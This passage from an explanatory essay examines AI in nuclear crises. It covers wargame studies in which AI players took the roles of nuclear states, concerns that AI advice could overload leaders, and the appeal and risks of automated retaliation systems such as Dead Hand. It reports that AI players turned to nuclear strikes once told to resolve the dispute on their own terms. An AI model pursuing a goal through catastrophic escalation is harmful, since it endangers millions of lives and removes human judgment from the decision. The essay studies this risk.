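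Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found a different pattern in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). AI players took the roles of two nuclear states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. In the first version, they avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides still found ways out of the dispute. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

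This suggests that the objective matters a great deal, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot say which difference explains the milder results. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying the objective and the type of move. They add that even this would not reveal a bias present in every run.

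Their result is less reassuring than it appears, because a government would be unlikely to consult a military adviser that had no objective, and would ask for something much like "resolve this dispute on our terms". If such a goal is enough to produce nuclear strikes in a game, developers need to test the instructions that officials would actually use. Both experiments concern AI advisers and provide no evidence about the accuracy of satellite warning software.

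### Could AI overwhelm a leader?

In Payne's games, no person read the advice before acting on it. Slovic and Lin are concerned with what would happen if a leader did. Current AI, they argue, could overload the leader, amplify the blind spots in his or her thinking and speed up a spiral of escalation, none of which requires a malfunction.

Psychologist Paul Slovic is known for his work on "psychic numbing", people's tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. A system that ranks strike options by estimated deaths could make this worse by presenting millions of people as figures. It could also give a president more to read in little time and make the options look more certain than they are, so the president would have less reason to question them.

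Paul Scharre, whose books on military AI Payne cites, warns of a related danger, that algorithms may act faster than people can deliberate. If each side's software recommends a response within seconds, leaders who pause to think may believe they are falling behind. But overload depends partly on design. Engineers could build a system that gives the president a short assessment, including its degree of uncertainty, and shows which sensors give conflicting readings. The risk Slovic and Lin describe is credible, though a crisis simulation with human leaders would test it better than games between models.

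### Why would a state automate its threats on purpose?

A state could also deliberately automate its retaliation. The Soviet Union came close with Dead Hand, a system that SIPRI (2019) covers in its history of nuclear automation. Dead Hand was meant to allow retaliation even after a strike had killed the leadership, although officers in a bunker probably still had to send the final order.

Schwartz and Horowitz write in War on the Rocks that automating launch decisions can make nuclear threats more credible, because a computer doesn't factor in the stigma of using nuclear weapons or the risk of retaliation unless it is programmed to. Automation might therefore appeal to governments that want to make threats as well as to those that fear a first strike. Payne notes that Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments support the gain in credibility.

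Deterrence requires more than credibility. The enemy has to know the system exists, believe nobody can switch it off, and understand exactly what would trigger it. A misunderstanding about any of these could start the war the system was meant to prevent.

False alarms are also most dangerous when the response is automated. A leader who receives an alarm that is only 9% likely to be real can wait for the radar or ask whether an attack makes political sense. An automated system can also wait for the radar, if its designers allow it the time. But its threat is believable because no one can intervene, and in 1983 Petrov's intervention kept a false alarm from going further.
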